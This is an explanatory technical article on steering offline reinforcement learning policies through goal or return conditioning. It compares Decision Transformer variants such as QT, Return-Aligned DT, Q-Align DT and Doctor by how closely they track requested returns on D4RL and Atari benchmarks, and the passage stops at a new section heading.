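# Steering agents trained by offline reinforcement learning: conditioning on goals, returns and other signals

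## How a policy trained on fixed data can be given instructions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. The recordings might come from human drivers, a factory's control system, or earlier versions of the program. The basic method produces one way of acting, the one that should earn the most reward. Operators often want more control, such as the ability to set a destination, a target score, a spending limit or a style of driving. The common solution is to train the program with an extra input, called the conditioning signal, which the operator sets at deployment and can change without retraining.

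### Why recorded data are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning breaks behaviour into steps. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as the angles of a robot's joints or a camera image), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward before moving to the next state. The policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, and the return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come at a given moment. Many papers also reduce the weight of distant rewards with a discount factor γ, a number just below 1.

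Much of the field relies on predicting returns. The value function V(s) is the expected future return from state s under some policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected future return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

The usual case for learning offline is that trial and error costs too much: it could harm a patient, damage a plant or endanger road users, as Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, points out. But standard methods need trial and error to correct themselves. Q-learning, the best-known of them, trains Q(s, a) to match the target

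$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over every possible action a′, including actions that nobody took in that state. Suppose the recordings of a junction contain braking and coasting but never accelerating. The network still outputs a value for accelerating, and no recorded outcome holds that value in place. If it happens to come out too high, the maximum selects it, and the error then spreads to earlier states through their own targets. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) treats this under the name of extrapolation error. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as policies that exploit value which does not exist. An online agent would accelerate, get a bad result and lower its estimate. An offline agent never finds out.

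An offline method has to improve on the behaviour policy, which is whatever mixture of people or programs produced the recordings, while staying near it. Jeen places the methods on a spectrum from behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, to full reinforcement learning.

### Relabelling a walk

Plain cloning produces a mediocre policy if the recordings are mediocre, and it gives the operator nothing to adjust. Both problems ease if the network learns π(a|s, z), where z describes what the behaviour achieved. These descriptions are hard to obtain because recordings rarely include the actor's goal, and the actor may have failed to reach it anyway. Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by labelling each piece of recorded behaviour with the outcome it actually reached, as if someone had requested that outcome.

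In an invented example, an operator sends a robot from the hall to the kitchen. The robot gets lost, passes through a corridor and a library, and ends up in the garden. Every step subtracts one point, and the library holds a token worth five.

| State | Action | Reward | Label by place reached | Label by score still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | −1 | Garden | 2 |
| Corridor | East | +4 | Garden | 3 |
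| Library | North | −1 | Garden | −1 |

The walk is useless as a demonstration of reaching the kitchen but perfect as a demonstration of reaching the garden, so the first row now reads "in the hall, asked for the garden, go east". The same walk also demonstrates how to reach the library and the corridor, so its three steps yield six training examples. If the label is the score instead, the first row reads "in the hall, asked for 2 more points, go east". At deployment, the operator asks for 2 points and the program subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives, so the request becomes 3 after the first step and −1 after the second.

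The idea is older than deep learning. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It became popular through *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The player can still learn from the miss, because the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's simplest test was a row of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the agent loses a point at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random almost never succeeds. A standard Q-learning network solved the task only up to 13 bits. The same network easily solved it up to 50 bits when the researchers stored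 each episode a second time, with the pattern the agent had reached as the target.

Hindsight experience replay still learned a Q-function. In 2019 several groups dropped the Q-function and kept only the imitation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues developed a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method takes the return as an input, whereas a Q-function predicts it. Each command specifies a desired return and the number of steps in which to get it, and the right action can depend on both. In the group's four-state toy environment, the right first action for earning 1 point depends on whether the command specifies one step or two. With two steps, the agent earns 2 points and then loses 1.

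*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) independently introduced nearly the same algorithm. It treats a poor run as a correct example of how to get a poor score, so every recording can be used for training. Kumar and colleagues tried both the return-to-go and the advantage as labels and found the advantage more effective, though they reported a significant gap to the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. Ghosh and colleagues used states as labels instead of scores. Their agent imitated its own past trajectories, each relabelled with states it had later reached. They proved that, in deterministic environments, an agent that fits this objective closely also comes close to the best possible success rate. The proof assumes that the data-collecting policy gives every action some probability, which is true of few real data sets.

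These 2019 agents gathered fresh data as they improved. Removing that loop leaves a purely offline recipe, which the Decision Transformer made popular in 2021. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave the score version its name, return-conditioned supervised learning, or RCSL. Training minimises

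$$-\sum_{\text{trajectories}}\ \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

where g is the return of the trajectory. In words, the network learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the score that followed. At deployment the operator puts in a high score. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) uses the same loss with a later state of the trajectory in place of g.

### What the conditioned policy computes

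With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, these recipes converge to something that a short calculation can identify. Write β(a|s) for the behaviour policy and z for the outcome. The probability that a recorded actor in state s took action a and then reached z factors in two ways:

$$\beta(a|s)\,P(z|s,a) = P(z|s)\,P(a|s,z).$$

The last factor is what the network learns. Dividing through gives

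$$\pi(a|s,z) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(z|s,a)}{P(z|s)}.$$

The conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a ratio: how often the outcome follows that action, divided by how often it follows on average. This follows from Bayes' rule, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues start their analysis of return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) from it.

Numbers make it concrete. Suppose 100 recorded walkers left the hall, 80 going east and 20 west. Of the 80, 8 reached the garden; of the 20, 12 did. Then P(garden | hall) is 0.20, and a request for the garden gives

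- east: 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.40
- west: 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.20 = 0.60

A direct count gives the same answer, since 12 of the 20 walkers who reached the garden had gone west. Srivastava and colleagues define their policy as this kind of ratio of counts, and use a neural network because most states and commands never recur exactly.

The request triples the probability of going west. If everything after the first step goes as it did in the data, the success rate rises from 20% to 40%. Always going west would give 60%. The conditioned policy does worse than that because it imitates all the people who reached the garden, including some who took the worse route.

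Other limits follow from the same expression. An action with β(a|s) = 0 keeps probability zero whatever the request. If no recorded walker in that state ever reached z, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the network's output is extrapolated from similar cases. If every action leads to z equally often, the ratio is 1 and the signal has no effect. P(z|s, a) also counts arrivals at z by luck as well as by skill, which causes the most error when the outcome is a high score.

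### Imitating, or also estimating value

RCSL and GCBC belong to a family of methods that only imitate relabelled data. Their advantage is stable training. The targets are recorded actions, which stay fixed, whereas a Q-function trains on targets that depend partly on its own changing estimates. These methods also never need the value of an unrecorded action. Their weakness is that each label describes a single trajectory. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the return of one run can differ widely from the average return of the action that began it. Imitation also has no step that joins the first half of one trajectory to the second half of another, which researchers call stitching.

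The other family also learns a value function and must avoid the runaway maximum. The version that recurs most often is implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). Training Q only on the actions that the recorded actors took next would avoid evaluating unseen actions, but it would yield the value of average recorded behaviour. IQL needs the value of the best recorded behaviour, which it approximates by changing how it penalises errors.

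Ordinary regression fits V(s) to the mean of the recorded actions' Q-values, because it penalises errors above and below alike. Expectile regression penalises them unequally:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The squared error gets weight τ when a recorded action is worth more than V(s) and weight 1 − τ when it is worth less. If two actions are equally common in a state, one worth 0 and the other 10, the best fit for V(s) at τ = 0.5 is their mean, 5. It rises to 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9, and approaches 10, the value of the better action, as τ approaches 1. The calculation uses only actions in the data.

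The Q-function then trains on the target r + γV(s′) with the ordinary symmetric penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues kept the two functions separate because an asymmetric penalty on Q would favor lucky transitions as well as good actions, making a gamble that succeeded once look like a sound choice. With the symmetric penalty, Q averages over the environment's possible transitions, and only V favors the better actions. Because V(s′) is part of the target for Q(s, a), high values at late states propagate to earlier states, even across different trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the method in essentially this form, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds on it, with 0.7 as the typical τ.

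IQL ends with value estimates and still needs a policy. It takes one from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a method that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived by asking for the largest expected improvement over the behaviour policy that stays within a fixed distance of it. The solution is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

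In practice this is behavioural cloning with each recorded action weighted in proportion to exp(A/λ), where A is the action's advantage, so the network copies good actions more strongly than bad ones. A smaller λ strengthens this preference. In the hall example, if going east has advantage −1 and going west has +4, the probability of going west rises from 20% to about 29% with λ = 10, about 75% with λ = 2 and about 97% with λ = 1. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because very large ones can destabilise training.

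The AWR policy and the Bayes formula both multiply the behaviour policy by a factor that favours some actions, but they differ in when someone chooses that factor. In AWR the engineer fixes λ before training, so the finished policy has nothing left to adjust. Kumar and colleagues showed how close the two are by starting from a similar constrained problem, whose solution weights every trajectory by its exponentiated return, and splitting that solution into two parts. The first is an unweighted imitation of trajectories given their return. The second is a distribution over which returns to request, and it contains all of the weighting. The preference for high returns is then set through the policy's input instead of the training loss, so an operator can choose it each time the policy is used.

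The two families can also be combined. A value function can take a goal as an extra input, with a reward for reaching it. The policy is then conditioned on the same goal, and a learned advantage determines which recorded actions it copies. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the IQL and AWR losses for goal-reaching agents.

### Measuring control

Controllability here means the extent to which changing only the conditioning signal lets an operator produce the behaviour that the signal describes. It is separate from performance, since a policy that earns the top score whatever the operator requests performs very well but gives the operator no control.

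For numerical requests, the natural measure is tracking error, the gap between the requested and obtained outcomes, usually averaged over many episodes. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, call a policy consistent when this gap is small, and give an example where it is large. One action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 chooses the first action and gets an average return of 1, so its tracking error is 99.

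Some papers report the correlation between desired and obtained returns instead of the tracking error. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether their agents responded to the command or had merely learned one good way to act. They gave a trained agent in a lunar-landing simulation a range of desired returns, ran 100 episodes for each, and found a correlation of about 0.98. This is good evidence that the agent responded to the command, but a small tracking error would be stronger evidence, because an agent that always obtained half the requested return would also have a correlation of 1. Some of their other agents did not produce very low returns on command. The training procedure kept only the best episodes so far, so late in training the network saw few examples of low returns.

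For goals, the measure is the success rate, which is the share of episodes that end at the requested goal, averaged over a set of goals. This rate depends on what counts as reaching the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues accepted an object within a fixed tolerance of its target. Ghosh and colleagues considered only the agent's position when time ran out, so a slow, safe route counted as much as a fast one. For styles, a rule or a classifier judges whether the agent shows the requested style at each moment, and the measure is the share of time that it does. That share means little without a comparison. If a walking robot crouches 70% of the time when given the label "crouch", a reader also needs to know how much it crouches under the other labels.

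A poor result on any of these measures can occur simply because the network barely uses the signal. The state alone often predicts the recorded action quite well, and one extra number among dozens of inputs is easy to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they appended the command to the state. Their results became considerably more reliable when they let the command multiply the network's internal activations, so that it changed how the network processed everything else. Kumar and colleagues made much the same change and also got substantially better results.

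## Decision Transformer: asking for a score

The Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known policy that takes a score as its instruction. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, trained by return-conditioned supervised learning. Just as a language model predicts the next token (piece of text) from the tokens before it, the Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a record of behaviour that includes the score the operator wants.

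### From a requested score to an action

Each time step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The walk through the hall, the corridor and the library from the previous section would read

2, hall, east, 3, corridor, east, −1, library, north.

Chen and colleagues put returns-to-go in the sequence instead of rewards because the model has to choose actions based on future rewards rather than past ones.

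A separate layer for each kind of token converts it into a list of numbers, and the model adds a learned code for the time step. The transformer then combines the tokens through attention. At every position it computes a weighted average of the information at that position and all earlier ones. The weights, called attention scores, sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. From the result at the state token, a final layer predicts the action. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques, training minimises the squared difference between the recorded action and the prediction,

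$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2,$$

over stretches of K consecutive steps. For video games, which have a short list of possible actions, the loss is the log-probability loss of the previous section. Neither loss checks whether the agent would obtain the return written in the token. The model learns to copy actions, and any ability to hit a target has to come from the way returns and actions go together in the recordings.

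Deployment is a loop:

1. The operator sets the first return-to-go, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The model predicts an action from the last K steps, and the agent carries it out.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, adds the new tokens to the record and goes back to step 2.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the subtraction as a closed-loop control mechanism. A robot that has collected 900 of a requested 1,000 points now receives a request for 100, and if it responds properly it slows down. This feedback disappears when all the reward arrives at the last step, because until then the program has nothing to subtract. Chen and colleagues tested that case on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On their best data set, Decision Transformer's score went from 107.6 to 107.3, where 100 is the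 level of an expert. The score of Conservative Q-learning, the value-based method they compared it with, fell from 111.0 to 9.0. These tests measured how high the model scored, though, and a model can score highly even if the exact number requested has little effect on its behavior.

It is unclear how much of this depends on the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to RvS, a small ordinary network that takes only the current state and the desired return. It matches the Decision Transformer on most of the standard robot tasks, which suggests that conditioning on the return accounts for most of the performance there. On Atari games, however, the history mattered. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a single step, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They hypothesized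 that the recordings mix many policies and that a longer history lets the model work out which one it is continuing. If so, a longer history may also weaken the effect of the requested return, because once past actions reveal how skilled the actor is, the return-to-go adds little information.

### Control in the first experiments

Most tests of the Decision Transformer and its successors use D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. The three standard robots, hopper, walker2d (a two-legged walker) and halfcheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), all earn reward mainly by moving forward. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" recordings come from a single policy that scores about a third as high as the expert, and "medium-expert" adds recordings of an expert. "Medium-replay" contains recordings of an agent as it trained up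 to the medium level, including its early failures.

Across these nine combinations, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 when given a high target return, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning. Chen and colleagues then varied the target over a wide range on the medium-replay recordings and four Atari games. Target and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task, and matched almost perfectly on Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d. On some games, such as Seaquest, the model could obtain a higher return than the best episode in its data when the target was set above that episode's return.

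The researchers also tested whether a high request simply makes the model imitate the best recordings, by comparing it with a clone trained on only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. On the medium and medium-replay robot data, the two performed about equally, averaging 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for the selective clone. On Atari, where the researchers used 1% of the available recordings, the selective clone had too little data to learn from and scored 28.5 on Breakout, compared with 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. A high request therefore works somewhat like a filter on the data, but the network still trains on the poor episodes.

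The Decision Transformer tracked its target closely on robots when trained on recordings with a wide range of scores. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on other data sets, scaling the target from zero up to its usual value. The model still responded to the target, but it strayed further from it on the medium and medium-expert data, which lack poor episodes. A data set made by one competent policy contains hardly any examples of how to earn a low score, so the model can learn little about how to produce one.

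### Why the request loses its influence

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) wanted a policy that could perform at any requested level. One of their examples is a video game that needs opponents for both beginners and experts. Without such a policy, developers can retrain an agent for each level, or save partly trained versions and test how well each one plays.

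They began their diagnosis with a Decision Transformer trained on medium-replay data for the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. If a policy earns exactly what the operator requested, the return-to-go is zero at the end of the episode. The Decision Transformer's return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line for every target and finished far below zero. The robot collected reward at the same pace whether it still had most of its target to earn or had already passed it.

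Tanaka and colleagues then looked at the attention scores in the model's first layer. Most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to returns. Since the weights sum to 1, more weight on states leaves less for returns, so the action prediction receives hardly any information about the target return.

Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer takes the returns out of the main sequence and feeds them back through two added components:

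- The Sequence Return Aligner is an attention layer in which states and actions can attend only to returns-to-go. The weights still sum to 1, but all of that weight now has to fall on returns. A learned scaling factor sets how strongly the result counts when the model adds it back to the states and actions.
- The Stepwise Return Aligner uses only the return-to-go of the current step. Small networks convert it into a scale γ and a shift β, and the model replaces each normalised state or action vector x with (1 + γ)x + β. The request thus multiplies the network's internal signals, much as in the 2019 agents of Srivastava and of Kumar.

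The test used seven evenly spaced targets per task, between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in that data set. In the paper's introduction, Tanaka and colleagues report that their model's absolute error was 54.9% lower than the Decision Transformer's for robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine and 34.4% lower for Atari. In their results section, they give 44.6% and 65.5%. Averaging the errors for individual tasks supports the second pair, with reductions of about 45% and 69%. The figures in the introduction look like the share of the error that remained. One game, Qbert, also contributes much of the Atari gain. The Decision Transformer's error on it was 184 (with a standard error of 137) and the new model's was 41. Without Qbert, the Atari reduction is about 49%.

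Removing one component at a time showed that their relative importance depends on the task. The stepwise component mattered more on the robots. On the ant, the error was 19% of the Decision Transformer's with the stepwise component alone, 42% with the sequence component alone and 15% with both. The sequence component mattered more on Pong, where the error was 59% of the Decision Transformer's with that component alone and 91% with the stepwise component alone. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this difference to the longer delay between action and reward in Atari games.

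The architecture could not make up for missing data. On the halfcheetah medium data set, its error was 36.3, almost the same as the Decision Transformer's 36.9. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely lopsided distribution of returns in the data. Low attention is also unlikely to be the whole explanation elsewhere, since later work achieved a large improvement by changing only the training loss.

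### QT: better scores, worse tracking

Several groups tried to improve the Decision Transformer by adding a Q-function. Their usual aim was a higher score, in particular on tasks that require stitching. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built one of the strongest, known as QT. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DT}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \hat a)\big],$$

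where the first term is the Decision Transformer's imitation loss and the second rewards any predicted action to which the Q-function assigns a high value. The second term has the same form whatever return-to-go the model receives. When the token asks for a poor score, the imitation term pulls towards the actions that earned poor scores and the value term pulls towards the best action available.

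The requested return has even less influence when QT is deployed. To avoid tuning the target by hand, Hu and colleagues have the program try several targets at each step and execute the resulting action with the highest estimated value. QT averaged 89.8 over the nine D4RL robot data sets, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. Choosing actions this way is sensible if the only goal is a high return, but it doesn't help an operator who wants a particular score, such as 40.

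Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured how this affects control. They retrained the Decision Transformer, the return-aligned model, QT and others, and compared them with their own method, Q-Align DT. They requested scores ranging from a random policy's to an expert's in steps of 100 reward points, which gave at least 32 levels for each robot, and ran 30 episodes for each request. They then calculated the root mean square of the gap between requested and obtained scores, which penalises large misses more heavily than a plain average does.

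| Data set | Decision Transformer | Return-aligned model | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, medium-replay | 18.67 | 14.27 | 35.93 | 6.39 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 11.38 | 6.49 | 39.69 | 10.1 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 30.93 | 50.15 | 28.25 | 17.8 |
| walker2d, medium | 30.69 | 18.68 | 38.25 | 6.25 |
| hopper, medium | 16.08 | 14.99 | 31.42 | 8.39 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 29.22 | 25.23 | 28.07 | 12.36 |
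| walker2d, medium-expert | 18.88 | 10.15 | 63.71 | 6.84 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 16.92 | 8.18 | 21.39 | 11.7 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 19.79 | 17.55 | 21.24 | 1.24 |

The mean errors are 21.39 for the Decision Transformer, 34.22 for QT and 9.01 for Q-Align DT. With requests spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an error of about 29. QT does worse than that on average. Its error of 63.71 on walker2d with medium-expert data matches that of a policy that scores about 107 on every request.

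Yet QT performs much better by the usual standard. Its benchmark scores over the nine data sets total 808.6, against 685.4 for the Decision Transformer. The change that improved its performance also made it harder to steer, so anyone choosing between the two models by benchmark scores alone would pick the less steerable one.

The table also shows that the return-aligned model tracks requests better than the Decision Transformer on eight of the nine data sets. The exception is halfcheetah with medium-replay data, where its error is 50.15 and the Decision Transformer's is 30.93. Tanaka and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same data, with errors of 1.8 for the return-aligned model and 7.2 for the Decision Transformer. The results most likely differ because Tanaka and colleagues only requested returns between the bottom and top 5% of those in each data set, whereas Yang and Zhang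 requested returns up to expert level on every data set, including those with no expert data. This difference probably also explains why Yang and Zhang did not find the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues had reported for the Decision Transformer on the halfcheetah medium-replay data.

### Q-Align DT: a higher request must mean a better action

Yang and Zhang kept the Q-function but gave it a different job. They begin with a constraint:

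$$\min_\theta L_{\text{SL}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\partial\, Q\big(s, \pi_\theta(s, R)\big)}{\partial R} \ge 0.$$

Here the loss again trains the model to imitate the recordings, by predicting states as well as actions, and R is the requested return-to-go. The monotonicity constraint requires that the estimated value of the chosen action not decrease when the operator raises the request.

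Computing that derivative at every step would be slow, so the training procedure compares two requests. It takes a stretch of recorded behaviour, adds a random amount δ to all its returns-to-go, and lets the model predict an action with and without the change. If the higher of the two requests leads to the action with the lower estimated value, the loss grows by the size of the difference:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} \big|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)\big| & \text{if the order is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

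Suppose that a request for 500 points leads to an action worth 40 and a request for 800 leads to one worth 35. The penalty is 5, and training pushes up the value of the action chosen for 800. The penalty would be zero whether that action were worth 41, 45 or 90, so it only enforces the order. The imitation loss, which ties particular returns to particular recorded actions, has to determine how much better the action should be.

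Wang and colleagues had used a critic (a learned value estimate) more directly, pulling the expected return of each action towards the requested return. Yang and Zhang use the order of the actions' values instead of the values themselves, because Q-functions trained on fixed data often have the wrong scale, and such errors affect the order less. When they added random noise to the critic's training targets, the score on halfcheetah with medium data fell only from 65.5 to 63.4 at the highest noise level. They also tried a version that kept widening the gap between two actions already in the right order. This reduced the hopper's score from 102.5 to 42.9 and the walker's from 95.1 to 14.3, which supports leaving correctly ordered pairs alone.

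A statistical argument also supports the constraint. The error of an imitating policy grows with the number of policies that training could have produced, and monotonicity rules out most of them. With ten actions and ten levels of request, an unconstrained model can assign actions to levels in 10 billion ways in each state. Only 92,378 of those assignments never move to a worse action as the request rises. This reduction helps only if the critic ranks the actions correctly.

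This is why the critic gets special treatment. An ordinary critic trained on the recordings learns the value of average recorded behaviour, and it says little about how well the policy could do at higher requests. Yang and Zhang therefore train it on the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s', R + \Delta)\big),$$

where Δ is a fixed bonus added to the requested return. The critic learns what an action is worth if the policy then continues as though the operator had asked for more. With Δ at zero it evaluates roughly the recorded behaviour, and with a large Δ it approaches the value of the best behaviour the data support. The bonus has much the same role as the expectile τ in implicit Q-learning. Raising it improved scores on halfcheetah at the price of slightly worse tracking, and very large values can make training unstable.

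Updating the critic in this way was essential. When Yang and Zhang trained it once and then froze it, the average tracking error rose from about 9 to about 23, slightly worse than the plain Decision Transformer's. Most of the added error came from requests for low returns. When asked for a modest score, the robot fell over within the first few steps and scored close to nothing. A low but non-zero return requires a controlled slow walk, and a critic that doesn't distinguish between kinds of poor behaviour gives no guidance towards it.

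Q-Align DT also includes a small convolution layer that passes information between neighbouring tokens. To see which change mattered, Yang and Zhang added each one separately to the Decision Transformer. The convolution alone lowered the mean error from 21.39 to 19.27, while the ranking penalty alone lowered it to 12.76 without changing the architecture. This suggests that the Decision Transformer's architecture was already largely able to act on the requested return, but its original training did not require it to.

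The method also had the highest total score in the comparison, 856.9, so control does not have to reduce performance. However, the return-aligned model tracked the requested return more closely on two of the three hopper data sets. The method also works less well when reward is rare. In AntMaze, where the ant earns reward only for reaching a goal, the rank correlation between the critic's estimates and actual returns was 0.36 on one data set and 0.26 on another, compared with 0.94 for the hopper with medium data. With correlations that low, a ranking penalty based on the critic will often enforce the wrong order.

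#### Using a score to set a speed

Halfcheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so requesting a certain return is close to requesting a certain speed. Yang and Zhang used this to test control. They put models trained on the ordinary medium-expert data into a task where the robot must run at a given speed between 0 and 3. The new reward is the negative gap between actual and target speed, again with a penalty for effort, and episodes last 200 steps instead of 1,000. The models received no further training, and only the requested return changed from one target speed to another.

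Q-Align DT averaged −142.3, the Decision Transformer −764.6, the return-aligned model −754.7 and QT −824.6. No target speed is above 3, so a robot that stood still for all 200 steps would score no lower than −600. The other three models did worse than that, most likely because they ran much too fast. Some methods trained on the speed task itself also did worse than Q-Align DT, including PEARL (−273.6), while MACAW did slightly better (−121.6). The best result, −38.6, came from a model that was also given a few steps of expert behaviour at the target speed.

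Yang and Zhang call this zero-shot transfer, which is accurate for training but leaves out some preparation. The effort cost depends on how the robot moves, so nobody can calculate in advance which return corresponds to which speed. For the slowest and fastest targets, Yang and Zhang tried 40 candidate returns in the simulator and kept the best, then interpolated linearly for the speeds in between. They calibrated the other transferred models the same way. With five candidates, the result was still −158.5. An operator would need only a few trial runs to calibrate the control, but a fixed set of recordings can't provide them.

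The straight line is the more informative part of the result, because it appears only if equal steps in the request produce roughly equal steps in speed. Q-Align DT's advantage was less consistent at higher speeds. In a longer test with targets from 4 to 10, it was best on average, but the return-aligned model did better at 6, 7 and 8, and the plain Decision Transformer also did better at 6.

### Requests above anything in the data

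*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing a target return as a trade-off, because a target that is too low makes the agent imitate mediocre episodes and one that is too high takes the model outside its data. Operators often want the best possible result and may enter a very large target, but the network can only extrapolate to a return it has never seen. The Seaquest result shows that a model can sometimes exceed its best recorded episode, though imitation gives no reason to expect this in general.

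In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this problem by deleting the episodes with the highest returns from the medium-replay data for the hopper and the walker, then asking for returns up to and beyond the best that remained. The Decision Transformer often missed its targets where the remaining data were thin. Masked trajectory modelling, which trains a transformer to fill in randomly hidden parts of a trajectory, usually came closer. The researchers' own system, Doctor, stayed closest to the requested return across a wide range of targets, including some near or above the highest return left in the data.

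Doctor adds a check before each action. It draws many targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and estimates each action's value with a value function that shares the same transformer. It then executes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. If the operator asks for 60 and the candidates are estimated at 48, 57 and 66, the agent takes the one at 57. QT also generates several candidates, but it would take the one with the highest estimate, 66.

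The same rule applies when the requested return is out of reach. If the operator asks for 90 and the nearest value is 66, Doctor takes the most valuable action it has found, as QT would. It therefore aims for the best return it can get, whereas a plain Decision Transformer would extrapolate from an unfamiliar target.

Pei and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the true value of the chosen action differs from the request by at most ρ + 2ε, where ρ is the distance from the request to the nearest candidate's true value and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. If the nearest candidate is 3 points away and the estimates are off by no more than 2, the chosen action is within 7 points of the request. Drawing more candidates reduces ρ and leaves ε unchanged. In the experiments, tracking on the hopper improved as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 300. The bound does not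 guarantee the same accuracy over a whole episode, because errors can build up from step to step.

With medium data, removing the check raised the error from 16.2 to 26.2 on halfcheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 on hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 on walker. The check adds little time because the model processes all the candidates together. Each decision takes 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the Decision Transformer. The model can still overshoot low requests. In a small maze where reward depends on closeness to a goal, requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

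Q-Align DT trains on very large requests. The random change δ that it adds to the return-to-go has a standard deviation of at least 10,000 points on the robot tasks, while the hopper's whole range from random to expert is about 3,250. Most comparisons are therefore between an ordinary request and one far outside the data, and the model learns that the extreme request must not lead to a worse action. Yang and Zhang prove that under idealised conditions, with every action present in the data, the policy approaches the highest-valued action as the request grows. On halfcheetah with medium data, the method scored 65.3, compared with about 43 for imitating the same recordings.

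The rest of the range up to 100 stayed out of reach, which probably explains most of the remaining tracking error on that data set. A policy that met every request up to 65 exactly and stayed at 65 for anything higher would have an error of about 12, and the measured value is 12.36. This failure is fairly benign for an operator, because asking for too much still gets the best the policy can do. But raising the request past the policy's limit has no effect, and the operator can't tell from the request itself where that limit is.

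Another solution is to specify the target return as a quantile. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that decides which notifications to send to users. Subtracting rewards by hand risked producing return-to-go values unlike any in the data, so the developers trained the model to predict the distribution of the return-to-go from the history so far. The operator chooses a quantile of that distribution. By choosing 0.9, the operator requests a return that only about one in ten comparable histories would exceed, and the model recalculates that return at each step. This keeps the request close to what the data contain, but the operator can no longer specify an absolute score.

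Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor in EpiCare, a simulation of long-term medical treatment in which the recorded decisions came from a cautious artificial clinician. They requested 40% and then 80% of the highest return in the data. The Decision Transformer's behaviour hardly changed between the two. Compared with plain cloning, Doctor achieved 22% higher returns and 52% fewer adverse events at the lower request, and 65% higher returns and 40% fewer adverse events at the higher one. Because the requested return affected both outcomes, an operator could not ask for the larger benefit with the smaller risk.

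## Why asking for a high score fails when luck or rare data is involved

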